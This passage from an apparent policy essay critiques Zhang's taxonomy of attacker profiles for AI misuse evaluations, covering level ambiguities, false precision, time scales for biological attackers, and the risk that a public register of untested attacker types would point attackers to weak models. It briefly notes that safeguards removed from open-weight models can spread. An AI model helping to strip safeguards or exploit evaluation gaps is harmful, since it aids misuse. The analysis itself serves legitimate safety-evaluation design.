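Zhang compares experts on AI risk to the agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record. Six agencies gave noticeably different ratings, and researchers attributed 38% of the divergence to the agencies choosing different attributes to rate. If experts on AI risk are similar, a shared list of attributes would remove a substantial part of their disagreement, but less than half. But company ratings are a distant comparison, and nobody has measured the equivalent share for AI.

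### Whether the approach would work

Zhang wrote the taxonomy as a master's project at Tsinghua University, submitted in June 2026, and has not tested it on a real evaluation. Zhang's examples suggest that the levels are hard to apply. Zhang puts the graduate researcher at level 2 for technical sophistication, which means running one's own copy of a model, but describes this person as having little experience beyond ordinary chatbots, which is level 1. In the other example, Zhang puts a criminal group at level 3, which requires owning and controlling its infrastructure, but says that the group rents it.

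Two companies using Zhang's taxonomy could easily make different choices about the same attacker, which would defeat the purpose of a common language. Testing how often this happens would take little effort, and the taxonomy needs such a test. McCaslin and colleagues ran a similar one before publishing STREAM. They had five people use a draft to score the same two company reports, then reworded the criteria in response.

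A profile made of numbered levels can also look more exact than the knowledge behind it. The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, far more than the number of biological attacks on record. Zhang calls the levels of technical sophistication a heuristic, lets analysts give a range when they are unsure, and describes the highest financial level as preliminary because there is so little data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defends its own uncertain figures by arguing that specific numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", but advises against basing decisions on the exact values. The same defence works for profiles if people use them to find disagreements and not to certify that a model is safe.

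The time scale is too coarse for biology. It has three levels for anything up to a month but only one for everything over six months. In Righetti's model, most of the science and engineering graduates who succeed without AI have worked for at least six months. A novice who gives up after seven months would have the same profile as one who continues for five years, although the second is much more dangerous.

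Attackers can also buy or recruit what they lack. Zhang's financial attribute covers purchases, including hired staff and outside services, so a rich attacker who rates low on infrastructure is not necessarily weak. But Aum Shinrikyo attracted scientists with its beliefs, an ability that a budget does not measure. Other people may also supply a missing skill for free, and a profile of the attacker would not show that help. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying these models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. They also warn that once one person has removed a model's safeguards, the altered version can spread to many others.

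An analyst can partly allow for this by changing one attribute at a time, which Zhang's scheme makes easy. If raising a group's knowledge from level 2 to level 4 changes the judgment of uplift, the group's ability to recruit a specialist deserves as much attention as its current members.

Publishing a single profile does little to help an attacker, but Zhang's larger plan carries more risk. Under that plan, companies would publish their profiles, outside auditors would check that the tests matched them, and a public register would list which kinds of attacker each test had covered and where gaps remained. Recording the profiles before the results are known would stop a company from choosing a profile to suit its results, but a real attacker might use the list of gaps to find models that nobody had tested against people like them.

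Zhang would leave sensitive details out of the public register. McCaslin and colleagues propose a fuller approach for company reports, in which the company omits the sensitive details, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about what it saw. Outsiders would have to trust the independent body, but they could still learn the attacker's training, budget and time, which they need to interpret the result.
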